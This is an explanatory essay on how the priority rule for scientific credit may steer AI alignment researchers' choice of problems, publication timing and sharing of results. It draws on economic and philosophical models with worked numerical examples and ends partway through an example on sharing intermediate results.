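# How credit for being first shapes what alignment researchers study and publish

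## How scientific credit works and who hands it out in alignment research

The priority rule is the norm in science that credit for a finding goes to whoever makes it public first. A second team that independently reaches the same result a month later gets less credit or none, and scientists say that the first team has scooped it. The rule matters to researchers because credit gets them jobs and grants. One hypothesis is that in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, the rule steers researchers towards quick problems that end in a publishable score, and away from slow conceptual work and reporting failures.

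### Credit in place of profit

Races and quarrels over who was first run through the history of science, from Newton and Leibniz over calculus to Darwin and Wallace over natural selection. The sociologist Robert K. Merton explained in 1957 why scientists care so much about being first. Once they publish a result, anybody may use it, and the one property right they keep is "the recognition by others of the scientist's distinctive part" in producing it, as Merton put it in a passage Stein quotes in *Week 5*, a lecture on the economics of science. Merton later collected 264 cases of "multiple discovery", where separate people found the same thing, so scientists often did have rivals. Bryan and Williams (2021) point out in *Innovation* that, in Merton's scheme, publication establishes who was first, and the citations that follow roughly measure how much the finding mattered.

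The economists Dasgupta and David (1994), in *Toward a new economics of science*, treated the priority rule as the answer to the problem of how to reward people for producing knowledge. Knowledge is hard to sell because buyers want to see an idea before paying for it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. Companies get around this with patents and secrecy, while science rewards researchers with credit, but only if they disclose their findings.

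Why pay only the first? Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996), in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, who draw heavily on the earlier work with David, go through the reasoning:

- Outsiders can't observe how hard a scientist works. Anyone paid for effort could slack and claim to have worked hard.
- Outsiders can check a published result, so the reward has to depend on results.
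- When a second team turns up with the same result, it is often hard to tell how far behind it was, or whether it copied.
- The safe course is then to give the whole reward to the winner, a division of credit that economists call winner-take-all.

David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*, compares research with coal mining. A second miner's ton of coal is worth about as much as the first miner's, but a second paper that exactly repeats the first is worth far less, though it still helps to show that the first was right. If only those who came first were paid, everyone else would have no income, so universities pay researchers a fixed salary, usually for teaching, and researchers earn credit on top of that.

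Two side effects follow from the same argument. A scientist who fails at a hard problem gets sympathy but no admiration, because outsiders can't easily tell a hard-working failure from idleness. Scientists also hold back partial results, for fear that a rival will use them to reach the bigger result first. David adds a third effect, which seems to count against the hypothesis. Since peers decide what counts as important, researchers benefit from choosing problems whose answers other people will build on. That doesn't sound like a push towards trivial work, and a good conceptual framework is the sort of thing that others build on.

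There is some evidence that scientists will give up money for these rewards. Stein describes a 2004 study in which Stern compared the job offers of biology postdocs who had several to choose from. The postdocs seemed to accept about 20% less pay for more scientific freedom. That freedom included permission to continue their own projects as well as to publish, so they weren't giving up the 20% for credit alone.

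### What alignment researchers produce

This theory is about public, university-style science, which alignment only partly resembles. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on how the field publishes, modern alignment grew from the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. Most academics dismissed it as fringe until recently. AI companies and nonprofits now do a growing share of the work, and the companies operate partly under the economists' other regime, that of secrecy and profit.

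Alignment projects produce very different kinds of work. TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021, is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a score. It has 817 questions that tempt a language model into repeating popular falsehoods, and anyone with a new training method can run it and report a higher score. Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is conceptual work, a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything it can reach into more of them. It offers an argument, and no score can show whether the argument is right. Other projects produce negative results. In March 2025, a Google DeepMind team reported that sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into readable pieces, did worse than a much simpler method at spotting harmful intent in users' requests.

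Priority is easy to settle for scores, which are dated, but harder for concepts, because somebody can nearly always find an earlier version. For example, Transformer credits Bostrom with having "popularized" the paperclip maximiser in a 2003 paper, which leaves open who thought of it first.

### Who hands out the credit

Machine learning conferences are the formal channel. Volunteer reviewers there judge full papers, and an acceptance counts for a career much as a journal article does in biology. ICLR (2026), one of the largest, had 19,525 valid submissions this year and 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, or a little over four reviews each. Being first matters here mostly through the demand for novelty, because a reviewer who knows of an earlier paper with the same result will mark the later one down. NeurIPS (2026), another of the big conferences, now has authors choose a contribution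 type, and "Concept & Feasibility" and "Negative Results" are among the options. So the organisers have at least made a box for the kinds of work that the hypothesis expects to go unrewarded. (Newer venues, such as the Alignment Journal, are also trying to give credit for other kinds of work.)

Conferences are slow, though. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Machine learning researchers post preprints, which are papers they make public before review, partly to get round slow publishers and partly to lower the odds of being scooped. Being first matters most directly with preprints because they carry a date.

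Researchers also get attention from the preprint. Adam Gleave, the founder of the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, says that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter by the time it opens, and that there is less reason to publish at one if a researcher's standing depends on "how many Twitter likes you get". He said this in an interview, and Transformer gives no data to support it. If Gleave is right, the race ends before the conference, on the day a team posts its result and people notice. But people are more likely to notice researchers who are already known, a tendency Merton called the Matthew effect, so a famous team that posts second may well get more attention than an unknown team that posted first.

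Many alignment researchers publish first, or only, on the discussion site LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Discussion there is quick and often detailed. Writers become members of the Alignment Forum by earning "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. The moderators say that doing alignment research for a living isn't enough. Membership is therefore credit for a body of work, and being first with any single result probably counts for less.

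Researchers can only enforce the priority rule if they all read the same record, and alignment has at least two, including the forums and the mainstream academic venues. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, don't engage with the mainstream venues and so "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. If the complaint is fair, some of those newcomers get credit for methods that others found first.

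Grantmakers can't reward whoever finished first, because a grant pays for research that nobody has done yet. They have to judge the topic and the applicants, whose past firsts are one part of their track record. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI (it is also Transformer's main funder). Funders' preferences can change what a field studies even when nobody is racing to be first. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames the surge of work on mechanistic interpretability on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Hendrycks thinks the surge is misguided and is not a neutral observer, but the mechanism he describes is plausible.

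Training programmes hand out credit at the start of a career. The best known is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. Applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. With so many applicants, selectors will tend to favour whatever they can judge quickly. This could create much of the pressure to choose quick, easily scored projects even if nobody cared who was first.

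The biggest reward may be a job at an AI company. The median technical salary at OpenAI is roughly five times the average computer science PhD stipend, and David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on the best models. It is hard to tell from outside how much recruiters care about priority. A widely seen first result surely helps, but solid engineering work shows skill even if another team got the same result a week earlier.

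One feature of the field might soften the priority rule everywhere. The case for paying only the winner rests on outsiders being unable to tell how close the loser was, and Barba Navaretti and colleagues allow an exception: word gets around about half-finished work if the runners-up already have a good record. Alignment looks like a strong case of this. Transformer describes funders and researchers who live and work in the same handful of buildings, many of them in Berkeley, San Francisco and London. People there often know who was close. So the priority premium, the extra credit that the first team gets over the second for the same result, could be smaller in alignment than in a big anonymous field, at least for insiders. A student whom nobody in those buildings has met has only the date on the preprint. (This is a guess from the theory, with no data behind it.)

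### Four claims inside the hypothesis

The hypothesis bundles together four claims that could be true or false separately:

1. Most of the credit for a result goes to the first team.
2. The prospect of that credit moves people towards problems that they can finish quickly and that others can judge easily.
3. It makes them rush, or hide what they have. Rushing means cutting short maturation, the time a team spends improving a finding before making it public. Hiding means keeping back intermediate results, the publishable steps on the way to a larger one.
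4. It keeps negative results in the file drawer, the body of completed studies that nobody ever published.

The other claims depend on the first less than they seem to, because researchers act on the premium they expect for being first, whatever its actual size. Structural biologists are the only group for whom Stein compares the expected premium with the actual one, and they expected a much bigger premium than the data on their races show. Researchers might therefore distort their work to avoid a loss that is mostly imagined.

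The third claim covers both publishing too early and delaying publication, so almost any timing could seem to confirm it. It needs to predict when each happens. The effect described in the fourth claim may not depend on competition. The economists say failure earns nothing because nobody can see the effort behind it, which is just as true for a scientist with no rivals, so negative results could go unpublished even in a field where nobody is racing to be first.

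### Pressures that look like priority

Four other pressures can produce the same behaviour. A rough way to tell them apart is to imagine that there is no rival team, in which case haste or secrecy caused by fear of losing a race should mostly disappear.

Reviewers would still favor novelty and high scores even if researchers weren't competing to be first. A team that no one is racing to publish first can still have a careful paper rejected because its method is familiar or its benchmark score isn't the best. This pressure is the hardest to separate from the priority rule because both reward being new. A researcher who drops a conceptual project for a benchmark project could be responding to either.

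Company clearance, where an employer decides what its researchers may publish, would also survive, and it often works against priority. Barba Navaretti and colleagues give the example of the transistor, which a group at Bell Laboratories discovered in December 1947. Its inventors, John Bardeen and William Brattain, had an interest in establishing priority by publishing in the *Physical Review*. The company wanted time to understand the device for its patent filings, so it kept the discovery secret for about seven months. To outsiders, this would have looked the same as scientists keeping quiet to protect a lead.

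Some researchers also withhold findings because of information hazards, which are true findings that could cause harm if they spread, such as a cheap way to remove a model's safeguards. An author who withholds such a finding gives up the credit for it and risks someone else publishing it. An observer who looks only at published work could easily mistake this for hoarding.

The last factor is the belief that little time remains. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, imagines how someone might reason who expects AGI, roughly AI that matches people in all areas, to take off within two years: "We can't be standing around writing." Such a researcher would hurry, as one racing for priority does, but might not publish at all. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that alignment researchers outside academia tend to give for avoiding the usual machine learning venues: everyone they want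 to talk to already works with them, they don't know how to write the papers, and they are too busy and nobody wants to. The list doesn't include fear of being scooped, but people who stay away from conferences may be the ones who already cared least about credit for being first.

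## Models of how a reward for being first steers the choice of problems

The philosophers who first modelled ambition in science feared that scientists who cared only about truth would all crowd into the most promising approach, which is nearly the opposite of the worry about alignment. They found that a selfish wish for credit could spread scientists across approaches. Economists later showed that people competing for a reward can still crowd too much, and into the wrong problems.

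### Why credit-seekers spread out

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a community of chemists who want to find the structure of a "very important molecule". They can study X-ray photographs of it, or guess and build models. Everybody agrees that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance, so every chemist uses X-rays. But only model-building would have worked, so they never find the structure.

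In Kitcher's example, the chemists in a neighbouring country want to win a prize. He assumes that if a method works, everyone using it is equally likely to win. A chemist's chance of winning is therefore the chance that the method works, divided by the number of people using it. As more chemists use X-rays, each one's chance of winning falls, until one of them would have a better chance by building models.

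In the simplest version, n people using a method succeed with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly the method responds to extra people. Researchers who each want the prize for themselves then divide between two methods in roughly the ratio of the methods' values of p. Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.1, and p is 60% for X-rays and 30% for building models, with no chance that both work. If everyone uses X-rays, the community succeeds 60% of the time. Prize-seekers split 68 to 32 and succeed 88.7% of the time, nearly as often as with the best possible split, 53 to 47, which succeeds 89.4% of the time.

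The result is weaker when a method needs a critical mass. Kitcher also tries a curve on which the first few people achieve almost nothing, then progress speeds up and finally levels off. Suppose each method needs 30 people to reach its full prospects, with everything else as before. One chemist who leaves a crowd of 100 for model-building has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of the prize, compared with 6 in 1,000 for staying. Eight would have to leave together to improve their chances. A big community can therefore get stuck with everyone on one method. Kitcher's remedy is the lab director, who can move a whole group at once. A new conceptual programme in alignment could easily follow this curve, since a lone theorist has nobody to check or extend the work. A funder or a large lab could move a group into it, as the lab director does.

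Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used this kind of reasoning to defend the priority rule. He treats any system of scientific rewards as a way to distribute people among research programmes. He argues that rewarding only the first to succeed does this especially well when later successes add little, as in much of science.

In a later paper, *Herding and the quest for credit*, Strevens (2013) considers several causes of herding, in which a programme ends up with far more researchers than is best. Crowding limits herding because each new entrant expects less credit. But in one of his cases scientists start with a bias towards a "predictive program", and crowding only reduces that bias. A shared preference for benchmark scores could work in the same way.

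Ambition has worse results in other models. In Heesen's *The credit incentive to be a maverick*, scientists trade off a project's impact, chance of success and speed, and those who maximise credit don't form particularly effective communities.

### Ten researchers and two problems

Kitcher's chemists choose between two routes to the same goal, whereas the hypothesis about alignment concerns the choice of goal. A small example shows what changes. Ten researchers each pick one of two problems, and a solution to either is worth 10. Anyone who works on the easy problem solves it with a chance of 0.5, and anyone who works on the hard one with a chance of 0.1, independently of everybody else. If several people solve the same problem, one of them, picked at random, gets all the credit. (The random pick stands in for whoever happens to finish first.)

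| Researchers on easy / hard | Expected total value | Chance that someone solves the hard problem | Expected credit per person, easy | Expected credit per person, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 9.99 | 0% | 1.00 | none there |
| 9 / 1 | 10.98 | 10% | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| 5 / 5 | 13.78 | 41% | 1.94 | 0.82 |
| 4 / 6 | 14.06 | 47% | 2.34 | 0.78 |

If all ten researchers take the easy problem, someone almost certainly solves it, and each expects 0.999 in credit. A researcher who switches to the hard problem expects 0.1 × 10, or 1.00, which is slightly more, so one switches. A second would expect only 0.95 there, compared with 1.11 for staying, so researchers seeking credit settle with nine on the easy problem and one on the hard problem.

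The best split is four researchers on the easy problem and six on the hard one. They don't reach it because the credit a person expects from the easy problem can far exceed what that person adds to the expected total. With nine people on the easy problem, each expects 1.11, the average. But the ninth person raises the expected total by only 0.02, because the other eight would almost certainly have solved the problem anyway. The other 1.09 comes out of colleagues' expected credit. A second person on the hard problem would add 0.90, so moving one researcher there would raise the total by 0.88, but that researcher would expect 0.16 less. Even if someone arranged the best split, it wouldn't last, since anyone on the hard problem could raise their expected credit from 0.78 to 1.94 by switching to the easy one.

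Credit-seekers do better than a herd, but they get only about a quarter of the available gain, and the hard problem goes unsolved nine times out of ten.

In this example, the priority rule reduces crowding on the easy problem. Suppose everyone who solved a problem got the full 10, however many others had solved it. Work on the easy problem would then bring an expected 5 and work on the hard one 1, so all ten would choose the easy one. People choose the easy problem because it is easy, and only the prospect of competing with many others for the reward drives anyone away. If insiders in alignment do give generous credit to runners-up, as the theory in the previous section suggested they might, this model predicts more crowding on easy problems.

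Researchers who cared only about the total would reach four and six without a prize, as long as they could see where the others were working. Many people in alignment say they work in the field to prevent a catastrophe. To the extent that this motive guides their choices, models that assume researchers seek credit exaggerate the problem.

The nine-and-one result also depends on the size of the field. With nine researchers, nobody would take the hard problem, because a one-ninth share of the easy one is worth 1.11. With twenty, seven would take it, though fifteen would be best. In this example, growth in the field moves people towards neglected problems, while in Kitcher's critical-mass version it can keep them where they are.

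### Good problems, tackled too soon

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, study the gap between average and marginal value across an economy of open problems. They assume a fixed supply of researchers and problems of known value z. The chance that m researchers solve a problem is P(m), which rises by less with each added researcher. The winner gets the problem's full value, and each entrant is equally likely to win, so each expects zP(m)/m. Researchers switch problems until this average is the same on every problem that anyone works on. A planner would instead equalise zP′(m), the value that one more researcher adds.

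In the standard model of a patent race, the gap between a researcher's expected reward for joining and the value their joining adds grows as the race gets more crowded. As a result, problems above a certain value get too many researchers and problems below it get too few, including some that a planner would have staffed but that get nobody. One rough calculation finds that the best allocation would be worth at most about 20% more than the one competition produces. That figure depends on the assumption that there are many modest problems and a few very valuable ones.

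They think the losses over time can be far bigger. In their smallest example, two researchers have two rounds to work on two problems, one worth 3 and the other worth 1. In each round, one person working on either problem solves it with probability 3/8, and two people working on it together solve it with probability 1/2. Over a single round, the expected value is 1.5 whether they split up or both take the better problem. Over two rounds, starting on separate problems is worth 2.55 and starting together on the better one is worth 2.50, because if they split up and the better problem isn't solved, they can both turn to it in the second round. But a researcher competing for credit gains little from a good problem staying open, since someone else may well solve it. Each researcher expects 1.25 from joining the race for the better problem and only 0.90 from leaving it to the other, so they both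 join.

The work of switching problems makes things worse. When one team wins, everyone else in that race has to learn a new problem, and no team considers this extra work for others when deciding to enter.

One result of the model counts against the strong form of the alignment hypothesis. When Hopenhayn and Squintani let new problems keep arriving, competitors and the planner solve the same number of problems in the long run, with the same cut-off for which are worth solving. The whole loss comes from extra switching between problems. Competitors get to the good problems sooner and leave a poorer stock of open ones, but they don't permanently neglect anything the planner would have solved. This waste is a milder problem than the neglect of a whole kind of research.

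The authors trace all this to open problems having no owner. An owner would hire only as many researchers as were worth having. Patents come too late to help, because they give rights over solutions. The authors instead suggest subsidising less profitable or less feasible lines of work, for example with research grants, and point out that academic tenure already works partly as such a subsidy.

### Why prizes may not fix the direction

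This kind of crowding does no harm if researchers lose nothing by switching problems and never get in each other's way when they work on the same one. Everyone should then work on the best problem, solve it and go on to the next. In *The direction of innovation*, Bryan and Lemus (2017) still find that competitors choose badly under what Hopenhayn and Squintani say are roughly these conditions.

They find two distortions. Firms race towards projects that are easy but less valuable. The intuition is that a rival who takes a quick project will soon finish it, while a slow project will probably still be available next year. Firms also choose difficult inventions when they can keep a larger share of those inventions' value to society. These distortions can have opposite effects, so competition could make research either too timid or too radical. Only the race towards easy projects resembles the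 alignment hypothesis.

Bryan and Lemus argue that, to correct the direction of research, a policy has to take account of inventions that people could have made but didn't. Patents and prizes reward what somebody has found, so they may produce the right amount of research and still steer it in the wrong direction. In an abstract that the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017) posted before the paper was published, Bryan and Lemus also warned that such policies could do worse than no policy at all.

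In the example of the ten researchers, credit of about 25 to 31 for solving the hard problem, two and a half to three times what the solution is worth, would produce the best split, with six people on the hard problem and four on the easy one. Credit of 20 would also help, by putting four people on the hard problem. But whoever sets the bonus needs to know how hard the problem is and how many people are avoiding it. A prize committee that looked only at finished papers would see a solution to the easy problem nearly every time and a solution to the hard one a tenth of the time, so it could easily conclude that work on the hard problem was making no progress. The same would be true of a committee awarding an alignment prize for the best paper of the year. A funder who asks which questions nobody is working on has a better chance of getting the bonus right, but still has to guess how promising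 those questions are.

### Work that pays off later

Research can become too uniform even if nobody is racing to solve the same problem. Acemoglu (2011), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, considers a scientist who divides time between a technology people use now, such as petrol engines, and one they may switch to later, such as electric cars. Improving the current technology earns money immediately, but improving the future one earns nothing until people switch. By then, somebody else may have built something better on top of the improvement, leaving the original inventor with nothing.

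Suppose there is a 50% chance that people switch to the future technology and an 80% chance that someone improves on the scientist's work before they do. Each improvement raises quality by half, and the chance of success grows with the square root of the time spent. Under Acemoglu's equations, the scientist then spends less than 1% of the time on the future technology, while a planner would spend about 15%. As improvement by others becomes more likely, the scientist spends even less because others will take the reward, while the planner would spend more because others will build on the work.

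Safety research on AI systems that don't exist yet is a lot like the future technology in Acemoglu's model. If a problem is likely to appear only in much more capable models, early work on it brings little credit now, and someone with access to those models may redo it better. But unlike Acemoglu's inventor, scientists get something like a royalty, because later authors cite the work they build on. The bias against early work should therefore be weaker in alignment than in his model, unless people mostly cite the latest version of an idea.

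Acemoglu suggests diversity among researchers as a partial remedy. Some will work on the future technology because they enjoy it, are unusually good at it, or expect the switch to come sooner than others do. Alignment research began in roughly this way. If hiring and training programmes now select people with similar tastes, they may weaken this remedy.

How much harm these effects do in practice is uncertain. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) combined results from several studies with his own rough estimates and found suggestive evidence of substantial distortions in industrial automation, health care and energy. Those distortions come from side effects on other people and from firms' power over prices, so they are little evidence about the effects of credit for being first.

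### How well the models fit alignment

These are all theories, and the economists' versions are about firms that compete for money. Inferring from them that alignment researchers favour benchmarks takes extra steps, a few of which are weak.

One weak point is the meaning of "hot". Hopenhayn and Squintani call a line of research hot when its expected return per researcher, after costs, is high. A problem can be hot because it is easy or cheap, and they say their model is consistent with a bias towards low-hanging fruit. But a problem can also be hot because it is important. If alignment's problems were all equally difficult, the model would predict too many people working on the most valuable ones, including conceptual problems. Predicting a crowd around benchmarks requires the further assumption that a benchmark paper brings more credit for the effort. That seems plausible for a test like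 TruthfulQA, but it is a claim about alignment that doesn't follow from the theory. Mechanistic interpretability has also attracted a crowd, and much of that work isn't a contest for a score. Encouragement from funders may explain some of the crowding, but researchers would have crowded into the area anyway if they all saw it as promising.

Kitcher also assumes that any answer is "recognizably either correct or incorrect". That is reasonable for the structure of a molecule, a benchmark record or a precisely stated mathematical conjecture, but not for an account of what it would mean for an AI to share human values. In the example with ten researchers, one person works on the hard problem because its expected reward is 1.00, slightly more than the 0.999 from the easy problem. If there were even a 1% chance that peers would fail to recognise a correct solution, that person would go back to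 the easy problem. Poor recognition can therefore drive researchers away from conceptual problems, but it does so whether or not they are competing to be first, and careful reviewing would do more to fix it than changing who gets credit for being first.

The lack of a clear endpoint can also help conceptual researchers. When nobody can say that a question is closed, several frameworks can earn credit at the same time, and researchers lose less credit by being second. Winner-take-all models then describe the situation badly, so people must avoid such work for other reasons, perhaps because it is hard to tell whether they are making progress.

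Hopenhayn and Squintani assume that the private reward for a solution equals its value to society, or is the same fraction of that value for every problem, so that they can isolate the effect of crowding. Nobody has shown that this holds in alignment. Suppose the hard problem is worth 30 but still brings credit of only 10. The ten researchers would still split nine and one, for a total value of 13, when the best split would be worth nearly 25. Most of that loss would come from underrating the hard problem. Giving conceptual breakthroughs more credit than they deserve would help by pulling researchers towards them, and the fame of an unsolved problem may already do this.

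Strevens's defence assumes that a second success adds little. This is roughly true of a second proof of the same theorem, but less true of safety methods, because two independent ways to catch a deceptive model are better than one if each sometimes fails. Rewarding only the first team would then discourage useful work on the second method, even though both teams had set out to solve the same problem.

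Finally, the long-run models assume that researchers will always have more time. Many alignment researchers doubt this, and a short deadline changes the results in two ways. Leaving a valuable problem open for next year is worth less if there may be no next year, so the objection that competitors solve good problems too soon is much weaker. But a hard problem that competitors would have reached eventually may now never be solved, so the objection is again that competition neglects hard problems, which is more serious than the objection that it is wasteful. None of these models lets a team choose how long to polish a result or whether to share part of it, and these are the choices that a deadline and a rival might affect most.

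## Models of how a reward for being first affects speed and sharing

After researchers pick a problem, they have to decide when to publish and how much to tell their rivals before then. Charles Darwin thought the hope of being first made naturalists publish too soon. He complained that their practice of naming a new species after its first discoverer put "a premium on hasty and careless work" (quoted in *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein 2025). Economists and philosophers have since worked out when a wish for credit leads to haste and when it leads to secrecy.

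### How long to polish

*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models priority races in which each researcher has a breakthrough in private and chooses how long to let it mature before publishing. Waiting makes the paper better, but it gives a rival who may have had the same idea more time to publish first and take all the credit.

Competition lowers quality in this model, but not equally for everyone. When two researchers differ in ability, the more efficient one always lets ideas mature for longer. If that holds in alignment, the roughest work in a race should come from the weaker competitor, such as a student with little computing power racing a large lab. Improvements in finding ideas and in developing them have contrasting effects on quality, so the net effect of a tool that helped with both is unclear.

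Hill and Stein add a choice of how much to invest in starting a project, and they let the loser of a race keep part of the credit. Two scientists work separately on the same project. Each first invests time or money, I, in getting started (a structural biologist might try to grow a protein crystal) and succeeds with probability g(I). Anyone who succeeds then chooses a maturation time m. The finished project is worth P × Q(m), where P is its potential, meaning how much the field would value a perfect answer, and Q(m) is its quality, which rises with m by smaller and smaller amounts. Neither scientist can see whether the other has started or how far the other has got.

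A scientist with no rival should stop once quality is growing, in percentage terms, only as fast as delay reduces the value of the result. If r is the cost of delay, that point is where Q′(m)/Q(m) = r. A possible rival makes waiting more expensive. If the loser keeps a share s of the winner's credit, both scientists in Hill and Stein's equilibrium stop where

Q′(m)/Q(m) = r + g(1 − s) / (Δ[2 − g(1 − s)]).

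Here g is the chance that the rival started, and Δ is the longest possible gap between the two start times. The extra term grows when the rival is more likely to have started, when the two probably started close together, and when the loser gets less.

The model's main prediction is that the most promising projects are the most rushed. This results from the scientists' choice of how much to invest. Both invest more in a project with high potential, which makes a race more likely. Each expects a race and therefore stops sooner.

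To illustrate the size of the effect with made-up numbers, suppose quality after m years is 1 − e^(−m), each year of delay reduces a project's value by about 10%, the start dates can be up to a year apart, and the loser gets 41% of the credit. The equation then gives a quality of 0.88 for a dull project, where the chance of a rival is 10%, and 0.68 for an exciting one, where the chance is 90%. If the exciting project has three times the potential, it is still worth more than twice as much as the dull one, but less than it would be if a rival were less likely.

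Hill and Stein also consider a planner who cares about the result but not about who gets it first. The planner would wait exactly as long before publishing as a scientist with no rival, so all the extra haste caused by competition is wasteful. This conclusion assumes that nobody improves the first version. On a forum where readers find the mistakes in a rough post within days, publishing early does less harm and may even be the quickest way to produce a good version.

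### What the loser gets to keep

How much people rush depends heavily on the loser's share. A simpler version of the model, with the rival's behaviour fixed, makes this easy to see. (It is an illustration with invented numbers and doesn't come from Hill and Stein.) The rival publishes at a random time, after a year on average. Quality and the cost of delay are as before. The expected credit from publishing after m years is

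e^(−0.1m) × (1 − e^(−m)) × [s + (1 − s)e^(−m)].

The first factor accounts for the loss from delay, and the second for quality. The third is the share of the credit that the researcher can expect. The researcher gets all of the credit if the rival hasn't published yet, which has probability e^(−m), and a share s otherwise.

| Loser's share of the credit | Best time to publish | Quality | Chance of being first |
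|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 months | 0.48 | 52% |
| 41% | 15 months | 0.72 | 28% |
| 79% | 26 months | 0.89 | 11% |
| (no rival) | 29 months | 0.91 | 100% |

The shares of 41% and 79% come from structural biology. Researchers there expected a scooped project to get 59% fewer citations, but the real penalty was little more than a third of that (Kellogg Insight, 2025). Someone who believes the loser keeps 41%, when the true share is 79%, publishes 11 months too early by their own standards, which makes the paper worse and lowers their expected credit by about 7%. Telling researchers the real penalty might therefore do some good, at almost no cost.

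Researchers can also hurry without a rival. Suppose someone thinks advanced AI is so close that a result loses about 40% of its value with each year of delay. With nobody else working on the problem, this person should publish after 13 months, with a quality of 0.67. The researcher in the table who fears a rival and expects to keep 41% publishes later and with higher quality. A planner with the same forecast as the first researcher would also publish after 13 months, so this haste is a mistake only if the forecast is wrong.

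According to the hypothesis about alignment, slow conceptual work suffers most from racing. In this illustration, slowness alone doesn't increase the harm, but racing hurts slow work especially when someone quicker is after the same credit, perhaps with a cruder version of the idea. If an idea takes twice as long to mature and the rival takes twice as long too, a winner-take-all race lowers quality from 0.83 to 0.45, about the same proportional loss as the fall from 0.91 to 0.48 in the table. If the rival still publishes after a year on average, quality drops to 0.31.

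More competition can slow a researcher down. If the loser keeps 41% and the rival publishes after six months on average, the best time to publish rises from 15 months to 25, because the researcher will probably lose and does better by writing a good paper that comes out second. Hill and Stein exclude cases like this by assuming that start dates vary enough, so their link between competition and haste is slightly less general than it seems.

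### Small studies and cheap failures

Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021), in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, get a similar result from simulated scientists who only follow habits, rather than calculating carefully like those in the models above. Each has a usual sample size. Larger samples are better at detecting real effects but take longer to collect, so a competitor is more likely to publish first. Later generations tend to copy the habits of successful scientists.

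In the model, when being first pays more, sample sizes shrink over generations of scientists and the average study becomes less informative. They shrink less if coming second also pays, as under the "scoop protection" that some journals now offer, or if each new study takes longer to set up. Making science more efficient can therefore make it less reliable. The paper warns that faster journals may encourage worse work, and suggests that preregistration may encourage better work because it makes studies slower to start.

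Their most awkward finding for reformers is that large rewards for negative results also make samples smaller. Tiokhin's account of the project, *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, explains that credit in the simulation doesn't depend on how likely a study was to detect anything, so a small study that finds nothing earns as much credit as a large one.

In an invented example, half of all ideas are right. A small study takes one month to run and detects a real effect 30% of the time, while a large one takes four months and detects it 90% of the time. Both also take two months to set up, and both find an effect 5% of the time when there is none.

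If only positive results earn credit, large studies earn about a third more credit per month than small ones. Small studies would earn more without the set-up time, so the set-up time encourages large studies. Once a negative result earns more than about a ninth of the credit for a positive one, small studies earn more. Yet 42% of the small studies' negative results are wrong, compared with about 10% for the large studies.

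There is no rival in this example, so ending races for priority wouldn't fix the problem. Testing a method on one model with a few training runs is probably the closest machine learning equivalent of a small sample. Reviewers for the new "Negative Results" option at NeurIPS would have to check whether the authors tried hard enough for their failure to be informative.

One reviewer of the simulation found its major results "a bit inevitable given the assumptions of the model". That criticism is fair, and it partly applies to Hill and Stein's model too. If good work takes time and a rival can take the credit in the meantime, researchers obviously have more reason to rush. The models are more useful for working out what would reduce rushing than for showing that it happens, and none of them gives a reason to think the effect is large in alignment research.

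### Sharing the steps

In 1610 Galileo reported in an anagram that Saturn looked like a triple star. This let him prove he had been first if anyone else made the same discovery, without giving his rivals anything they could use.

Strevens, in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract* (2017), thinks the priority rule encourages scientists to publish a discovery at once, but to keep their data, methods and half-formed ideas secret until they have made it. Everyone would be better off if everyone shared, but each scientist does better by keeping quiet, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Strevens argues that self-interested scientists would therefore be willing to sign a contract to share everything.

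Suppose two evenly matched teams work separately on the same problem, and each has an independent 50% chance of ever solving it. Each team then has a 37.5% chance of getting the credit for being first, and there is a 25% chance that neither solves the problem. If sharing raises each team's chance of solving it to 70%, each team's chance of getting the credit rises to 45.5%. Both teams gain because the chance that neither solves the problem falls to 9%.

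The argument holds only if sharing doesn't change who wins when both teams could succeed. A team that is well ahead may not believe this. Suppose it has a 70% chance of finding a solution, its rival has a 30% chance, and it would win 80% of the races that both could finish. Its chance of getting the credit is about 66%. If sharing raised its chance of a solution to 80% and its rival's to 70%, and made the race even, its chance of getting the credit would fall to 52%, so it wouldn't sign.

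*Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (Heesen 2017) argues that scientists often don't need a contract to share their results. Large discoveries usually come in steps, and a scientist can publish each intermediate result and get credit for it. "Communism" here is Merton's word for the norm that findings belong to everybody.

In Heesen's game, competing scientists work through the steps of a project in a fixed order. Anyone who finishes a step can publish it, or hide it and start on the next step before the others can. Whoever publishes a step gets the credit for it and for any earlier steps that are still unpublished.

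Take two equally fast scientists and two equally hard steps, each worth 16 points of credit. One scientist has just finished the first step.

- **Publishing** earns 16 points now and an even chance of the other 16, which makes 24 expected points.
- **Hiding** earns all 32 points if the leader finishes the second step before the rival finishes the first, which happens half the time. Otherwise the rival publishes the first step, and the leader has an even chance of the second. That makes 20.

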